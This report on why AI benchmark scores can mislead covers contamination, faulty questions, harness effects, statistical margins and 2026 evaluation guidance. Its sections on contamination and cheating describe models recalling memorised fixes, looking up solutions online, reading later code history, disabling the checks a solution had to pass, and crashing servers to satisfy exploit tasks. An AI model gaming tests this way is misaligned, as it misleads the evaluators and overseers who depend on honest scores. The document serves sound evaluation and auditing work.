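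Kearns' alternative, the structured capabilities model, uses a model's size to help predict its abilities, then uses those abilities to predict its scores, allowing for error. He compared it with two older methods on public scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. It fitted the data better than latent factor models after an adjustment for complexity. It also predicted results on tests held back from the fitting better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size but don't allow for errors in the scores.

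This is promising, but it is a master's thesis that uses results from one leaderboard. The method requires each model's size, which many companies keep secret. Kearns also points out that published models aren't a random sample, since companies may release only those that did well in private tests. Statistical analysis can reveal a common factor behind several tests' scores without identifying it. If all the coding tests had leaked into the training data, a factor that looked like coding ability could partly reflect memorized answers.

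### Contamination

Contamination lets a model recall answers instead of working them out. An early way to detect it was to write new questions that resembled the old ones. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K with a set called GSM1k, and some models scored noticeably lower on it. Bean and colleagues regard such drops as a likely sign of contamination, though the new questions may simply be harder.

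In 2026, OpenAI looked for more direct evidence of memorization by having GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given each problem's solution and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one issue and its fix, including line numbers, from the problem's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint. Because GPT-5's questions might have contained the answers, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

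These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such an option around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 would have failed all 31 problems without having seen the material, its score was 6.2 percentage points too high. The best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

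An agent can also cheat during the test. Hamin and Edelman describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its old test transcripts for cheating. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, models succeeded by looking up solutions online in at least 0.3% of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by finding newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of transcripts and by disabling the checks that a solution had to pass in at least 0.2%. Cheating was more common on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models are supposed to exploit a particular security flaw. In at least 4.8% of transcripts, they succeeded by crashing the server in some other way.

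Most of these rates are too low to change a score much, but a single loophole can affect many problems at once. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's full history, including changes made after the issue, and the model read the solutions there.

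### Keeping the answers secret

The simplest way to stop agents from looking up answers is to cut off their internet access. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline. This makes the tests less realistic, because programmers normally use the web. For security tests, CAISI lets models install software and visit approved sites, since legitimate work can require looking up documentation or using an online database of factored numbers.

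Clear rules help too. CAISI used to tell models not to look up any additional details about a security flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code. The new rule allows models to download the source code but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. Someone still has to check transcripts to enforce such a rule, or the models that ignore it will get better scores than those that follow it.

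Keeping test questions private helps keep them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. Epoch AI, a research institute, doesn't publish the problems in FrontierMath, so readers have to trust its account of their quality. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* acknowledges that OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, supports the project. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's funding was originally secret.

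Publishing all of a test's questions and transcripts makes the results easier to check, but it also makes the test more likely to leak. The SWE-bench leaderboard includes records of how each agent worked. After the loophole in the project histories was discovered, other people could use these records to see which results it had affected. A compromise is to publish some of the questions and transcripts and keep the rest private.

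Private tests are also expensive to write. For GDPval, another OpenAI test, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. A public body could spread the cost and would have less of a stake in the outcome. NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026, testing models on unseen data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that handle both images and text.

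### Faulty questions

A test can also penalize good answers. OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the issue, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one. The other seven problems had other faults.

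The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a good model often failed them. Choosing problems this way tends to collect faulty ones, as it did in SimpleQA. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A model that solved 400 of the 500 problems, but none of the faulty ones, would score 80% overall and 95.7% on the sound ones.

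This audit mainly finds faults that make scores too low. The other 362 problems could have tests that accept bad solutions, and an auditor who reads only failures won't notice. A fair audit should also include a sample of the problems that models pass.

Replacing a faulty test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

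Problems written by experts can still contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The corrected version followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

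Errors in test questions can weaken a claim about how much mathematics a model can do more than they weaken a claim that one model is better than another, but only if they lower all the models' scores about equally. When the leading models score near the top of the scale, a few bad questions can determine their ranking.

Auditing a benchmark takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's audit needed at least 828 reviews, six for each of 138 problems, although three experts had already checked every problem before the benchmark's release. Correcting a benchmark also makes old and new scores incomparable, so Epoch AI had to rescore earlier models on the new version.

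### How the test is run

Two evaluators can get different scores for the same model on the same questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces the differences to choices that reports seldom describe in full. On coding tests, the most important choice is the harness, also called a scaffold. Changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Many rival models differ by less than 15 points.

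Even the number of problems varies. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 when it tested o3 and o4-mini, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports using 484. A model that solved 334 of 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

A model's score also depends on which company runs it. Anyone can host an openly available model, and Epoch AI compared several hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The Decoder reports that one model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others. Much of the gap came from hosting problems. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI marked a question wrong if it still had no answer after several attempts. These problems were worse for newer models, and people most want scores just after a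 release.

Other choices made no clear difference. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, the model's scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score in this range has a margin of error of about six points either way. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference and saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same settings.

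As with ARC-AGI-3, using a shared harness makes comparisons fairer, while testing each model in its best available product gives a better idea of its full ability. But developers may tune their own harness to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always keeping the grading the same, but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do.

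To stop evaluators from tuning prompts and settings to the test questions, the Network recommends using separate questions for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings and 20% to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 questions, this would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score.

The guidance also recommends checking that early results roughly match published scores, to catch faults such as a badly hosted model. This check is useful, but evaluators who look for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to confirm the developer's score.

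### Chance

A small set of questions leaves room for luck. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 90% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points either way. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 3,460 questions, and halving any margin takes four times as many questions.

A score's margin of error depends on the kind of accuracy being claimed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 450 questions right and the same 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of 2.6 points, because another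 500 questions might have been easier or harder for it.

Running each question several times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from random variation in a model's answers. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each question right, running all 500 questions five times would reduce the margin of error to 1.2 points. The extra runs would not change the margin for a model that gives the same answers every time.

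NIST also shows how to estimate both kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each result as depending on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. NIST tested the method on results from 22 leading language models. A set of these models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently than those about logical fallacies. The method often gives narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than a simple average does, and unusual difficulty estimates can help evaluators find faulty questions. However, it requires extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators need to check.

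### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them more precisely question by question than by their total scores. Suppose model A gets 450 of 500 right and model B gets 440, a lead of 2 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the lead has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so it could easily be luck.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models found many of the same questions easy or hard. If A alone is right on a questions and B alone is right on b, the margin for A's lead is:

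1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| 410 | 40 | 30 | 20 | −1.3 to 5.3 points |

The scores are 90% and 88% in both rows. In the first, only one model is right on 20 of the questions, and A is right on 15 of those, which is fairly good evidence that A is better at questions like these. In the second, only one model is right on 70 questions, and A is right on 40 of those, which could well be chance. The calculation is easy, but it requires the result for every question, and developers often publish only the total. Both models must also have attempted the same questions under comparable conditions.

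### Questions that come in clusters

All these margins assume that the questions are independent. SWE-bench Verified's problems come from only 12 projects, and a model that knows one project's code well may solve many of its problems. The effective number of questions is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of questions per cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The same formula gives the number of independent votes in a panel of graders. If 500 problems were split equally among 12 projects, even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the effective number of problems to about 165. The margin of error for a score of 90% would then be 4.6 points instead of 2.6.

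Evaluators can allow for this by calculating the margin from differences between clusters, but 12 clusters aren't enough to estimate it well. Adding problems from the same projects wouldn't help much. A better test would need more projects, and each one takes work to set up because its code has to run reliably in the test environment.

No margin of error covers the other faults, such as leaked answers.

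### Official guidance in 2026

Governments published much of their advice on these problems in 2026. In January, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluator's aims, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's report on statistical models followed in February.

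The International Network's July guidance builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to explain how the test questions relate to that aim. They should then read some of the questions, compare model graders' scores with human graders' scores, and report margins of error. They should also keep full records of the model's version, settings and answers so that others can check the result, and report any output in which the model suggests that it may be being tested.

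The guidance applies mainly to tests that other people have built, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. An evaluator can therefore follow it closely and still make a claim that the score doesn't support. It also doesn't identify which steps matter most when an evaluator can't do them all, which a small organisation would probably want to know first. Reading 50 questions and their answer keys is a good first step, because it takes little time and can reveal faulty questions and a poor match with the intended use.

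In August, NIST began consulting on another draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing events that produce data on the qualities an organisation cares about. This could improve content validity, since a hospital can test a model on its own kind of work. But a test that only one hospital uses is harder for outsiders to check, and its results are harder to compare with those of other organisations.

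NIST presents its advice on benchmarks as voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. As the International Network notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in the real world. To demonstrate it, a developer would need evidence like METR's comparison with maintainers, which takes far more work than running another benchmark.
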